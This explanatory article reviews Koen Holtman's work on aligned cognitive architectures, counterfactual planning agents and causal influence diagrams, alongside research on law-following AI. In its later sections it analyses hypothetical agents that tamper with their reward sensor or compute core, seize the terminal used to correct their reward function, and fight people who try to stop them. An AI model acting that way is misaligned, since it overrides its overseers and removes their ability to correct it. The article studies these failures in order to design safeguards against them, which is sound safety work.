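# Koen Holtman on Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures and Graphical World Models

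## Cognitive architectures and what society can demand of them

AI alignment is the problem of keeping the actions of AI systems in line with human goals and needs. Koen Holtman, an independent researcher in Eindhoven, the Netherlands, published two connected papers on it in 2021. The first, "Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems", came out in January, and Holtman began a series of online posts explaining it in February. It is a mathematical paper on agents that plan inside a deliberately altered model of the world, and it was written with artificial general intelligence (AGI) in mind, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In December, Holtman (2021) turned to a political question in *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures*, discussing without mathematics what society can usefully require of the people who design AI. Holtman presented a first version at a workshop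 of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and then posted an extended version with four more diagrams.

Holtman has a PhD in software design from Eindhoven University of Technology and used to work as a systems architect in industrial research and development. A systems architect decides which parts a product needs and how they connect, and Holtman approaches AI in much the same way. Holtman's 2021 research had no outside funding.

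### Basic terms

Suppose a company runs a website on which software chooses what each visitor sees. The software acts once per time step, and at the end of each step a small program, the *reward function*, computes a single number, the reward. The reward might be the company's profit in that step, which the program looks up in a database. The software's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it has observed. A *reinforcement learner* is an agent that learns from experience which actions bring the most reward over time. It tries to maximize a weighted sum of all future rewards, usually written r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Such an agent can therefore accept a loss now for a larger gain later. To choose well, it needs a *world model*, which is some way of predicting what will happen, including what each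 possible action would lead to.

Holtman applies his central term, *cognitive architecture*, to people, companies, governments and autonomous AIs. A *cognitive process* is everything that happens inside an entity from perceiving the world to starting an action, and a *cognitive architecture* is the set of interconnected building blocks inside that process. Researchers had long used the term for human and machine minds, often in neuroscience work that tries to reverse-engineer the human mind, which Holtman does not aim to do.

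A company's cognitive architecture consists of its staff's thinking and the written and unwritten rules and goals they work under. Once the company lets an AI make some decisions, the AI becomes part of that architecture while also having an architecture of its own. If the business model or the whole market works against human needs, nobody should therefore expect the company's AI to behave better, and society's demands may be better directed at the business model or the market regulator.

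The definition is broad enough to include a thermostat. This does little harm, because the term is meant for comparing systems. Someone who knows how a well-run company keeps itself within the law, for example, can look for the corresponding part in an AI.

### Three barriers to debate

Many authors have called on AI researchers to change course. Holtman addresses these researchers and everyone else in the alignment debate, and names three barriers that keep the participants from arriving at specific demands.

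People outside the field are unsure what is technically possible. They cannot press for a safeguard without knowing whether anyone could build it, which puts them at a disadvantage against specialists and people who quote specialists selectively.

The debate also focuses narrowly on reward maximisation. AI researchers usually equate intelligence with skill at picking actions that maximise some reward metric, and general intelligence with the ability to do this for any metric supplied. Holtman grants that this definition has served research well, since it yields benchmarks, but people who start from it tend to overlook every other part that a designer could add. Holtman added this barrier to the paper's summary later, having named only the other two in the abstract for the workshop version.

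Fashion also affects which methods researchers consider. Holtman observes that because people now call nearly all AI research "machine learning", the first impulse on meeting an open problem is to look for a machine-learning solution. Researchers rarely mention tried and tested methods, known as GOFAI ("good old-fashioned AI"), though these may work better or make the worst case far easier to analyse. Holtman gives the example of fairness in hiring. If a regulator requires a company to explain to a job applicant how its software avoids bias, the company often has to use GOFAI, because nobody can readily audit the inside of a deep neural network.

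### Who decides what "aligned" means

Holtman holds that the word "aligned" encodes a moral judgement and so has no single, objectively true meaning. Preferably, representatives of all the people affected should settle its meaning through informed debate and consensus-building. The AIs themselves do not take part. The resulting consensus is a social contract that gives each party rights and obligations, including the right to call an AI aligned once its makers have met the agreed obligations. Holtman also expects such contracts to help with arms races, in which each developer has a reason to skimp on safety as long as its rivals do.

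The parties may agree on something bad, or fail to agree at all. Holtman concedes that a consensus lends only a degree of moral legitimacy, and that it loses even that when nobody enforces the contract or updates it for new developments. The contract does not have to please everyone. Holtman, who has some experience of applied politics, has written that trying to offend nobody almost never works. But if the parties reach no agreement, Holtman's definition gives nobody the authority to call a system aligned, and it offers little guidance on harms that must be addressed before negotiations end.

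### Three designs

The simplest architecture in the paper is the *pure reward maximiser*. It observes its environment to establish the context of its next action, uses a predictive model to score every possible action by expected reward, and performs one with the highest score. A company that seeks only profit works the same way, and Holtman recommends the comparison as a way to find safety problems.

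Companies that also care about the law employ compliance officers, who block unlawful proposals whatever this does to profits. Holtman's *law-abiding reward maximiser* copies that arrangement. The software version of the officer takes a description of the proposed action and a description of the context, and returns a yes or a no. Holtman suggests building it as an *expert system*, a technology at its most fashionable in the 1980s, which draws conclusions by applying rules that people have written out by hand. The programmers would ask the legal department which laws the AI might break and turn those laws into computer-readable rules. For an AI that places advertisements, a decision then runs as follows:

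1. A software module lists the actions available, one for each advertisement that it could show to this user.
2. The expert system removes the illegal ones. If the user is a minor and the law forbids showing gambling advertisements to minors, those go.
3. A separate subsystem estimates the profit from each advertisement still on the list.
4. The AI shows one with the highest estimate.

Let R(a, c) be the predicted reward of action a in context c. The pure maximiser picks the action with the largest R(a, c) from the whole list, while the law-abiding one considers only the actions that are legal in c. Because illegal actions are removed first, an illegal advertisement cannot be chosen, however profitable it is. If the designers had instead subtracted an expected fine from R, a sufficiently profitable illegal advertisement could still have been chosen. Holtman adds that architectures of this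 kind are in routine use, and that experts tend to describe them in a short formula, although more people could follow a list of bureaucratic steps.

Holtman predicts that a machine-learning researcher who heard the demand for a law-abiding AI would probably instead suggest a project on using neural networks to convert legal texts into rules automatically. That problem was then unsolved, so a reasonable demand would have to wait until the project succeeded.

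The third architecture is the *generic reinforcement learner*. A machine-learning program builds a world model from the agent's record of observations and rewards. The agent uses this model to predict the total future reward for each available action, and takes the action with the highest total. The environment responds, the reward function calculates a new reward, and the cycle repeats with the longer record. This description is simplified, as many actual designs merge these components to save time or memory. Most also try some actions just to learn from them, which Holtman leaves out.

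Holtman treats every reinforcement learner as having a world model, which specialists would object to. They call a design "model-free" if it never builds a model that can project whole future states of the world. Some model-free designs, the policy gradient methods, learn only which action looks best next and cannot even score the alternatives. Holtman still counts what they learn as a world model because it encodes predictions about how the world links actions to reward. This stretches ordinary usage, but it allows society to make demands about the world model of any reinforcement learner, including the demand that it be deliberately wrong in some chosen respect. It also obscures the difficulty of inspecting these models, since a function that yields only a recommended action contains no legible description of the world.

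### Politics and systems engineering

Someone has to work out what these demands should be. Holtman describes a division of labour common throughout information technology. A specification team talks to everyone a new system will affect and writes down, unambiguously, what the computer should do. An implementation team then finds the most efficient way to make the computer do it. The specification team has to deal with conflicts of interest, because the people affected will judge its document by how the system changes the balance of power between them. Many technologists would like a career that lets them avoid these conflicts.

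Holtman argues that mainstream machine-learning research treats the reward function as the whole specification, so writing a good one falls outside the researcher's job. Researchers are left with the clean problem of maximising any reward function they are given, with benchmarks to settle who has done best. Holtman sees the same preference for clean problems behind the enthusiasm for learning a reward function from a human teacher, who might hold a remote control with one button for approval and one for punishment. The method saves programming labour and, in Holtman's reading, also offers the hope of automating away the awkward meetings.

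The evidence for this diagnosis is Holtman's own experience of gently encouraging individual experts to take up specification work. Holtman reports that the vast majority ignored, countered or deflected the suggestion. No survey backs this up, and an expert might decline for better reasons than distaste, such as a lack of training in negotiation. Holtman concludes that pushing researchers harder would be unkind and would probably fail, so others should lead much of the work. This conclusion does not depend on why the experts declined. Holtman sees many alignment problems as problems of politics and of systems engineering, which covers the whole path from specification to implementation, including the interactions between a product and society. In later online comments, Holtman expected the neglected work to grow mostly through "demand pull" from society, meaning laws and regulators that ban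 certain unaligned uses of AI.

Holtman announced the paper online under the slogan that alignment research is not a sub-field of modern machine-learning research. One reader doubted that anyone had said it was, and asked whether Holtman also rejected the common view that alignment is part of AI. Holtman did, "of sorts", replying that some parts of alignment research belong to AI research but the whole does not, because other fields have much to contribute, especially on managing the effects of deployed systems on society. The reader's objection to the slogan was fair, since few people say outright that alignment is a sub-field of machine learning. In the reply, Holtman defends a broader and more useful claim, because it bears on whom governments and funders should hire.

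### Can a programmer write down the law?

The law-abiding design depends on its expert system, and Holtman picked an example that suits one. The system needs only a date of birth and a product category to identify a gambling advertisement about to be shown to a minor, provided that the company knows the visitor's age. Much of the law is harder to define precisely. Legal scholars have doubted for years that programmers could translate it into code. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) collects examples of this doubt, including a 2016 warning that law does not always reduce to rules of decision.

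Their own proposal needs no such translation. AI agents built on large language models would read the law in its natural language, find the relevant provisions, keep track of amendments and consult human lawyers in hard cases. They would refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. O'Keefe and colleagues cite mixed early test results. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4 applied given rules to facts correctly 82.2 per cent of the time, but language models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2 per cent of the time. More recently, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that GPT-5 scores almost twenty percentage points above GPT-3.5 on LegalBench. On law school exams, GPT-3.5 got a B at most in 2022, while OpenAI's later model o3 earned several A+ grades.

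These results make part of Holtman's argument about fashion out of date. The machine-learning approach, which seemed stalled in 2021, now works, and for many purposes it removes the need to convert statutes into rules. It can also be applied to law that no expert system could handle well, such as the reasonableness standards found throughout the law, because nobody can list in advance everything that a reasonable person would do. One study in the proceedings compared human and machine judgements of negligence. Both jurors and language models gave more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness.

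Hand-written rules still have the advantage that an auditor can read them. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey the choices involved in making an AI obey the law. These include whether to seek a probabilistic assurance of compliance or a formal guarantee, whose law applies (that of the place where the servers stand, or of the developer, the user or the people affected), and whether to read a statute by its wording or its purpose. Programmers of an expert system have to settle such questions before it will run, while developers who rely on a language model can more easily leave them open. Kolt and colleagues also find that existing tests of legal compliance cover narrow fields, such as European data protection law. They call for tests of what agents do at work, such as whether they make fraudulent claims when writing advertisements.

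Some researchers are trying to get the benefits of both approaches by representing legal arguments as graphs of linked steps, which a program can check one by one. They have done this for American trade secret law and for the ownership of wild animals, and work on joining these graphs to language models is under way. Newer proposals also keep a role for Holtman's separate compliance officer but fill it differently. O’Keefe and colleagues imagine specialist "AI lawyers" in this role, advising other agents at machine speed.

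Whatever is inside the box, a filter that blocks every illegal action enforces the law perfectly, and people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. Participants in the 2025 workshop worried that automatic compliance could make some rules stricter in practice than legislators ever expected. Holtman's design gives a plain yes or no, which leaves no room for leniency. Somebody has to decide how strictly the machine should obey each law, and by Holtman's own account that decision belongs to the stakeholders.

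O'Keefe and colleagues propose that governments test agents before deployment and allow only those that reach a minimum score. They argue for this most strongly when AI would fill government posts, where immunity from lawsuits weakens the usual deterrents. They are unsure what to require of private companies in advance, since requiring approval could hamper innovation and personal liberty.

### Holtman's work on standards

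Europe already has a procedure for turning broad demands into technical ones, and Holtman has moved into this area, taking part in AI standardisation under the company name Holtman Systems Research. In December 2023 Holtman advertised a research analyst's post at the AI Standards Lab, a group that prepares material for standards writers. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024), which Holtman co-wrote, followed in October 2024. It catalogues risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage them, and it was placed in the public domain so that drafters could copy its entries straight into standards and codes of practice. The entries describe measures but do not specify when to use them. On the hardest step, judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, the catalogue's position is close to Holtman's in 2021. It recommends that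 the safety team and its managers investigate what society as a whole finds acceptable rather than decide alone.

In June 2025 Holtman, by then described as a standards expert at the Lab, helped update a public guide to standard setting under the EU's AI Act. The guide, *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2023), explains that the Act states which safety outcomes providers must achieve and leaves the technical detail to experts who write standards. A company that follows an officially approved standard is then presumed to comply with the law. This resembles the split between specification and implementation, except that the experts who fill in the detail must also help decide what is "acceptable" and to whom.

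The procedure has been slow. CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies responsible, missed the original delivery date of 30 April 2025, and that October they adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to speed up the work (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). Critics cited in the guide complain that the process is closed and dominated by well-resourced technology companies. Most of the experts receive neither pay nor travel costs, which makes it hard to include all the stakeholders that Holtman's social contract calls for. Working drafts are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether they include any of the 2021 designs.

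## Graphical world models, counterfactuals and learning agents

Anyone who wants an AI's world model to be wrong in one chosen way needs an exact notation for world models. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) uses diagrams for this and introduces them with a dice game.

### The dice game

A player throws a green die and a red die and adds the two numbers to get a score. The diagram of this game has a node X for the green die, a node Y for the red die and a node S for the score, with arrows from X and Y to S because the score depends on both. The function written above X and Y is D, which gives each whole number from 1 to 6 a probability of 1/6 and everything else a probability of 0. The function above S is addition.

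Informally, the drawing is a plan for a simulator. To simulate one game, a program follows the arrows and writes a number into each node, for example 3 into X, then 5 into Y and 8 into S. P(S=12) is the probability that the program writes 12 into S on its next run.

Formally, drawing the diagram amounts to asserting four equations. The arrows produce one of them: the probability of any combination of values x, y and s is the probability of x, times the probability of y, times the probability of s once x and y are known. In any such diagram, the probability of a full set of values is a product with one factor per node, and each factor depends only on the nodes with arrows into that node. The functions above the nodes produce the other three equations, which supply the factors. These are D(x) for the green die, D(y) for the red die and, for the score, a factor c(x, y, s) that equals 1 if s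 = x + y and 0 otherwise. Together they give the probability of any outcome:

probability of (x, y, s) = D(x) · D(y) · c(x, y, s)

Only a double six scores 12, so P(S=12) = 1/6 × 1/6 × 1 = 1/36.

Unlike addition, the effects of an agent's actions are seldom deterministic. To represent uncertain effects, Holtman puts square brackets around the function, which then gives a probability for each possible value of the node.

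### Theory and specification

Suppose somebody watches the game and sees a 1 on each die and a score of 12. If the diagram is a theory of the game, the theory is false, but if it specifies how to play, the player has made a mistake.

In the online posts that accompany the paper, Holtman uses this distinction to answer a common complaint about models of agents. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of open problems in the theory of agents, illustrates the complaint with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he affects only through the controller, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy is part of the world she acts on and can be changed by it. Standard models treat an AI like Alexei, with a policy that no action can alter, although a real AI runs on hardware that it might tamper with. Holtman agrees that such a model is obviously flawed as a theory, but he also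 reads it as a specification that requires the builders to make sure the policy inside the machine stays unmodified.

Holtman describes an agent whose reward comes from a sensor that counts newly made paperclips. The sensor sends its count to the agent's *compute core*, the hardware that turns sensor signals into actions. The agent can raise its reward by making more paperclips, by altering the sensor, or by altering the core so that a huge number appears there directly. Altering the core might wreck any safety software inside it. If the false number is large enough, even a 1 per cent chance of success makes tampering worthwhile for the agent.

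One remedy is to cap the reward at a constant M per time step, say 5,000 paperclips, so that tampering can never gain more than B = M + γM + γ²M + … in total. Another is to surround the sensor and the core with burglar alarms, and to subtract β × B from the reward in every time step in which an alarm detects an intruder. With β = 200, even a plan with a 99 per cent chance of escaping detection has an expected penalty of about 0.01 × 200 × B = 2B, twice the most that tampering could gain. But with a much larger β, the agent might divert resources to building defences around the alarmed zones, which could endanger bystanders. These measures also depend on how well the agent's learned model predicts the alarms, and Holtman accepts that some risk remains. The appeal to specification therefore answers the objection that the model is mistaken, but someone still has to show that a given machine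 conforms to the specification.

### Counterfactual worlds

Holtman defines a counterfactual world by copying a diagram and editing the copy. The original diagram, f, represents the world declared to be factual, which may be real or imaginary. The edited copy is called c. In the example, c has the constant 6 written above the red die, as if the die had a 6 on every side. Each variable's subscript identifies its diagram, so S_f is the ordinary score and S_c is the score with the altered die.

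Holtman says the labels make it possible to write P(S_c > S_f) = 5/6 "without ambiguity". The labels show which score is which, but they do not determine the probability. The value 5/6 is correct if the green die shows the same number in both worlds, because the counterfactual score is then higher whenever the factual red die shows less than 6, which happens five times in six.

If the two games use separate throws, the answer changes to 20/27, or about 0.74. When the counterfactual green die shows 1, the counterfactual score is 7, which beats the factual score in 15 of the 36 possible throws of the factual dice. When it shows 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, the counterfactual score wins in 21, 26, 30, 33 or 35 of those throws, respectively. The total is 160 out of 216 cases.

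The paper's formal definitions do not determine which of these answers is correct. Definition 4 turns the arrows of a diagram into an equation about that diagram's variables, and definition 5 does the same for the functions above its nodes. Neither produces an equation that links two diagrams. An appendix places all variables on a single set of possible outcomes, which guarantees that P(S_c > S_f) has a value but does not determine what it is. Depending on how the two games are correlated, it could be anything from 5/12 to 35/36. The lower limit is 5/12 because S_c is at least 7 and always beats a factual score of 6 or less, and the upper limit is 35/36 because S_c can never beat a factual score of 12.

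The missing assumption is part of the theory that Holtman adapted from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, describes a model with background variables, ordinary variables and an equation for each ordinary variable that determines its value. The value u of the background variables therefore determines all the ordinary variables. The counterfactual Y_x(u) is the value that Y would take if one replaced the equation for X with the constant x and left u unchanged. In the dice game, u consists of the two throws, g for green and r for red. The factual score is g + r. Replacing the equation for the red die with 6 gives g + 6, with the same g, so the probability that the counterfactual score is higher is 5/6.

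Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, use a small example to show why ordinary probabilities alone cannot answer counterfactual questions. Bob goes to 90 per cent of the parties that Ann attends and stays away from 90 per cent of those she misses. Tonight both are absent. Whether Bob would have come if Ann had depends on why he misses parties she attends, and the observed frequencies fit two different explanations. If he misses them only when he is ill or busy, the probability that he would have come is about 90 per cent. If he misses them only when he is angry with her, and then always does the opposite of what she does, he would certainly have come, since his absence tonight proves that he is not angry.

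Holtman says that the paper defines the same system as Pearl's "at a deeper mathematical level", but the printed definitions don't achieve this for comparisons across worlds. This is easy to fix by drawing both games in one diagram, with a single node X whose arrows lead to both scores. Then 5/6 follows from definitions 4 and 5.

A drawback of linking worlds in this way is that nobody can observe both of them. Pearl gives the example of patients who recovered under treatment but would not have recovered without it. No experiment can measure the share of such patients, since nobody can test the same patient both with and without the treatment. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026), a paper on a programming language for probabilistic reasoning, describes a method that duplicates a model's internal variables and shares the background ones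 between the two copies. The method assumes that all the background variables are independent of one another, which the paper calls a strong and untestable assumption.

Holtman's planning agents don't need any such link. They rank policies by expected total reward, and they calculate each expectation inside a single diagram. Pearl similarly writes the expected utility of an option x as the sum over all outcomes y of P(Y_x = y) · U(y), where U(y) is the utility of y. Each term concerns only one world. An agent may compare the totals, but it never needs the probability that one world turns out better than another given the same random events.

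### An agent in two diagrams

Holtman uses two diagrams to describe a learning agent, one for the world in which it acts and one for the world in which it plans. Earlier work on causal influence diagrams used a single diagram for the whole agent, which hides the role of the learning system.

The *learning world* contains a chain of environment states S_0, S_1, S_2, ... and an action A_t at each time step t. (S now stands for states, not the score.) A function, also called S, gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. This function represents the true dynamics of the environment, which the agent does not know. A third chain of nodes holds the *observational record* O_t. At each step, the agent adds the new state, the previous state and the action taken between them to the record. The record may start empty or with observations from earlier training.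 The agent's policy π(o, s) picks an action from the record o and the current state s.

The agent's learning system, written 𝓛, turns the record into a prediction function L = 𝓛(o), which is meant to approximate S. The *planning world* is a diagram that starts in the current state s, uses L in place of S, and adds a reward at each step and a policy for the agent to choose. The best policy in this diagram is π_p. Holtman defines the *factual planning agent* by π(o, s) = π_p(s), with L = 𝓛(o). This is a more exact form of the cycle of Holtman's generic reinforcement learner. At every time step the agent derives L again and plans in a new planning world, but it carries out the chosen action in the learning world. Finding the best policy exactly is usually impractical, so a real machine would use an approximately optimal one. Only the state s and the function L pass from the learning world to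 the planning world. Both are ordinary inputs to the planning diagram, so the gap in the dice example causes no problem here.

### Reasonable learning

A *perfect* learner would, after some time, always produce an L equal to S. This is possible in toy worlds but generally not in complex ones. Holtman therefore requires only *reasonable* learning, which means that from some time onwards L ≈ S with probability 1. How close L must be to S depends on the application, and the criterion might be a minimum score on a benchmark. The definition does not mention rewards, so it separates the quality of an agent's predictions from the quality of its goals.

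L has to match S for every combination of state and action, including actions that the agent has never taken. Holtman shows that checking L only against the record is not enough, because a learning system might produce a predictor that ignores the proposed action and instead uses a model of the agent's own hardware to work out what the agent will do. This predictor would fit the record perfectly, because the record covers only actions that the agent took, but it would be useless for choosing between actions because it would predict the same future for all of them. An engineer could expose it by setting up a state, forcing an action that the agent's software would never choose there, and observing the result. Preferring simpler predictors and making the agent occasionally take a random action also help.

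Holtman has linked this fault to the five-and-ten problem in *Embedded Agency*. In that problem, an agent can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill, and it reasons by searching for proofs about its own program. It may prove that taking the ten would yield nothing, and so take the five. The logic is sound because the agent does take the five, which makes any statement about what follows from taking the ten true by default. Holtman's agents avoid this problem because their definitions put no learned model of the agent's own policy into the planning world, and instead feed each possible action into L.

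Their choices are then only as good as L's predictions for untried actions. *Embedded Agency* accepts that an agent can eventually learn what its alternatives lead to if it explores regularly and faces similar situations often enough. This is little help with drastic actions that nobody wants an agent to try even once.

Realistic agents also see their environment only through limited sensors, so the planning world starts from an estimate of the current state. Its states may also have a different data format from real ones, which would prevent a direct comparison of L with S. Holtman suggests comparing sensor readings instead. For every starting state and action, the real and predicted readings should approximately agree with probability 1.

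This is a probability across two diagrams, and the missing link does matter here. Suppose the action is to toss a fair coin and a sensor reports the result. A perfect predictor gives heads a probability of 1/2. If each world tosses its own coin, the readings agree only half the time, and the perfect predictor fails the test. Comparing the probabilities of the readings instead would solve this. Holtman offers the test only as one possibility, and the agents do not use it when they plan.

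### Planning with a short time horizon

The factual planning agent tries to predict its future as well as it can. A *counterfactual planner* works in a planning world that its designers have deliberately made inaccurate. The simplest one in the paper is the *short-time-horizon agent*. Its planning world ends after N time steps, but the agent keeps acting indefinitely and builds a new N-step planning world each time it plans. The paper also describes agents with a stop button and with a terminal for updating the reward function.

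Suppose building a machine reduces reward by 1 unit now and adds 100 units twenty steps later. With γ = 0.99, those 100 units are worth about 82 now, so a factual planner builds the machine. An agent with N = 10 counts only the loss, so it does not build it.

Holtman claims three benefits for this short-sightedness:

- The agent never starts a long-term plan in which it invests in new capabilities that pay off only after more than N steps. This makes its actions easier for human overseers to interpret.
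- Mistakes in the reward function about events in the far future have no immediate effect on safety.
- If people and the agent ever came to an all-out fight, people could exploit its failure to look ahead.

The claim about long-term plans is narrow, because an investment that starts to yield returns within N steps still attracts the agent, and a series of them could make it very capable without any long-term plan. In the online posts, Holtman called the safety gains "somewhat underwhelming".

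*Open Problems with Myopia* raises a different objection to limiting an agent's horizon. An agent reasons in much the same way at each time step and may know this. It might therefore conclude that if it decides to help its later selves, its earlier selves have probably decided to help it, and so begin to cooperate with them. This objection does not apply to the short-time-horizon agent as defined, because the effects of anything its earlier selves did are already contained in the starting state s, which is the same for every policy the agent compares. The objection could apply to a system that was only trained to behave short-sightedly and not built to this definition.

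A reader of the online posts asked how the design would work for an agent that does not plan in time steps. People plan in chunks such as "I will go to the store", which cover a large and unpredictable number of small actions. Holtman replied that the designer can treat planning in chunks as an approximation, using a tiny time step, such as a millisecond, and regarding each chunk as a small policy that runs until it signals that it has finished. The learning system then has to estimate the state in which each chunk will end, the reward collected along the way, and how long the chunk will take. The planner adds up the durations and stops each imagined future after about N steps, so some futures run slightly over or under.

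Holtman conceded that the method fails if a system can learn the outcomes of its chunks but not their durations, but thought this unlikely, since the observational record can include time stamps and people are fairly good at judging how long their own plans will take. Even so, the horizon now depends on a learned estimate instead of being fixed in the diagram, so an agent that consistently underestimates how long its projects take will plan further ahead than its designers intended.

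## Causal influence diagrams for analysing and for designing agents

Holtman's planning worlds have to show what the agent chooses and what it tries to maximise, so he used *causal influence diagrams*, which DeepMind researcher Tom Everitt and several co-authors had proposed in 2019 as a way to compare designs for safe AI.

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with extra node types. Square *decision nodes* represent the agent's choices, diamond-shaped *utility nodes* represent the numbers whose sum it maximises, and round nodes represent everything else. An arrow into a round or diamond-shaped node represents causal influence. An arrow into a square node means that the agent can observe the node at the other end before it chooses.

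Holtman defines the *expected utility* of a diagram with utility nodes R_0, R_1, R_2, … as the expected value of R_0 + γR_1 + γ²R_2 + …. To find the *optimal policy* π*, one copies the diagram, replaces every square node with a round one and writes the same trial policy π′ above each of these nodes. The copy leaves no choices open, so its expected utility is a single number, as in the diagram of the dice game. The optimal policy is the π′ that maximises this number, with a fixed rule for breaking ties.

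### Reading incentives off the graph

Influence diagrams were first used to help people make decisions. Everitt's group uses them to predict what a machine will do after it has been trained to maximise a given objective. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) drew the best-known proposals for safe AGI as influence diagrams. One of their examples is a system rewarded for accurate predictions. If it predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week, and enough people trust it, the prediction may bankrupt the company and earn the system its full reward. In the diagram, a path of arrows leads from the prediction to the state of the world and on to the reward. To avoid this, a *counterfactual oracle* is scored on how accurate each prediction would be if nobody read it, so its diagram has no such path.

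Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turned this kind of reading into theorems about diagrams with a single decision D. The theorems rely on the idea of a *requisite* observation, roughly one that can tell the agent something useful that its other observations do not. To test an observation X, let Z be the set containing D and all the agent's other observations. X is nonrequisite if Z blocks every path, whichever way its arrows point, from X to the utility nodes downstream of D. Z blocks a path at a node W in either of these cases:

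- W is in Z, and the path's two arrows at W do not both point into W.
- Both arrows point into W, and Z contains neither W nor anything downstream of W.

Deleting the arrows into D from all nonrequisite observations gives the diagram's *minimal reduction*.

A diagram *admits* an incentive if some choice of functions for its nodes produces it. Everitt and colleagues proved that this happens exactly when the condition on the right holds.

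| Incentive concerning X | Question | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information (for X not downstream of D) | Would the agent do better if it could observe X before deciding? | After one adds an arrow from X to D, X is requisite |
| Response incentive | Does every optimal policy react to changes in X? | The minimal reduction has a directed path from X to D |
| Value of control | Would the agent do better if it could also set X? | The minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node |
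| Instrumental control incentive | Does the decision's effect on X matter for utility? | The diagram has a directed path from D through X to a utility node |

If the condition fails, the incentive cannot arise, whatever the functions are. A particular system may lack the incentive even when the condition holds, because a function can ignore one of its inputs. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses diagrams only to show that an agent lacks an incentive.

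Suppose a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. The diagram assumes that race influences which high school a student attends, that the school influences the student's education and therefore their grades, and that gender has no effect on grades. Gender can affect the accuracy of the prediction only through the prediction, so it is nonrequisite, and the minimal reduction removes the arrow from gender to the prediction. The path from race through high school to the prediction remains, so the model may have an incentive to treat applicants differently by race, even though it never sees their race. Removing high school from the model's inputs breaks this path.

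The second example in *Agent Incentives* is a system that picks posts to maximise clicks. In its diagram, a path runs from the posts through the user's opinions to the clicks. The system may therefore gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions and make the user easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it for *predicted* clicks instead, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. This change removes the path, so the group was already using diagrams to redesign a system as well as analyse it.

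The method does not measure how strong an incentive is, and it requires knowing the causal relationships first. Its definitions have also changed. Carey (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, found that the group's 2019 definitions overstated incentives by counting events the agent could not bring about. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) proposes a more general framework, partly because the existing incentive results covered only one agent making one decision. The limit to one decision is made less severe by the fact that choosing a whole policy can count as a single decision.

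### From one diagram to two

Since 2019, Everitt's group had drawn diagrams of agents that make several decisions in a row. Holtman extended the formal definitions in *Agent Incentives* to cover such sequences and added the discount factor γ. He also wrote a named function above each node, as in the dice diagram, so that a program can simulate the whole agent.

The two approaches also differ in purpose, because Holtman uses his diagram to specify an agent, while Everitt and colleagues use theirs as a theory of one. In their survey of safety frameworks, they call an agent's utility "a kind of fiction", which is justified if treating the system as a maximiser predicts its behaviour well.

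Holtman's second diagram can represent imperfect learning. When Everitt's group draws an agent in an unknown environment, a hidden node represents the unknown facts, and arrows run from past observations to each decision. The modeller supplies a probability distribution for the hidden node, and an agent following the optimal policy then draws the best possible conclusions from the observations. This kind of diagram cannot represent a learning system that draws worse conclusions, whereas Holtman's learning function 𝓛 can stand for any machine-learning program.

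In the second half of 2019, Holtman tried and failed to draw *indifference methods* as causal influence diagrams, and this led to the notation above. These methods add a balancing term to an agent's reward to compensate it for whatever it would lose through an event such as a shutdown, so that it gains nothing by preventing or causing one. The best diagram from that period, in Holtman's *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), shows three time steps of an agent whose reward function people can update. It fits an agent without the safety mechanism equally well, because the balancing term changes the numbers that the reward function returns but not the arrows in the diagram.

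Holtman devised and abandoned several other notations before finding that giving up balancing terms and using two diagrams worked. Holtman and Everitt's group were in contact during this time. Holtman's paper thanks Everitt for many discussions and Carey for comments on drafts. *Agent Incentives* thanks Holtman for feedback and lists a 2020 paper by Holtman among the applications of the diagrams.

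### The agent with an input terminal

Suppose the owners of an agent want it to maximise human happiness and, for lack of a better measure, give it a reward function that counts smiling people. The agent then finds a loophole, such as drugs that make people smile. An input terminal lets the owners enter an improved function that doesn't count people on such drugs, but it also gives the agent a new way to raise its reward.

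To model this, Holtman splits the state of the environment into two parts. I_t is the reward function that the agent's compute core receives from the terminal at time t, and X_t is everything else, including the terminal's hardware. In the planning world of the *factual* input-terminal agent, the reward at time t is I_t(X_t, X_{t+1}), so the agent expects to score each future step with whatever function the terminal supplies at that step.

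At the start, the terminal supplies a function that counts the paperclips made in each step. The agent can either make 10 paperclips or use its actuators to enter a new function, f_huge, which always returns 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Its planning world predicts these rewards:

| Action | Reward now | Reward next step, factual agent | Reward next step, counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 10 | at most 10 | at most 10 |
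| Enter f_huge | 0 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | same as after making paperclips |

For the factual agent, making paperclips is worth at most 10 + 10γ over the two steps, while entering f_huge is worth γ × 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so it seizes the terminal. As with tampering with the compute core, a 1 per cent chance of success is enough to make the attempt worthwhile, so the agent will even fight people who try to stop it.

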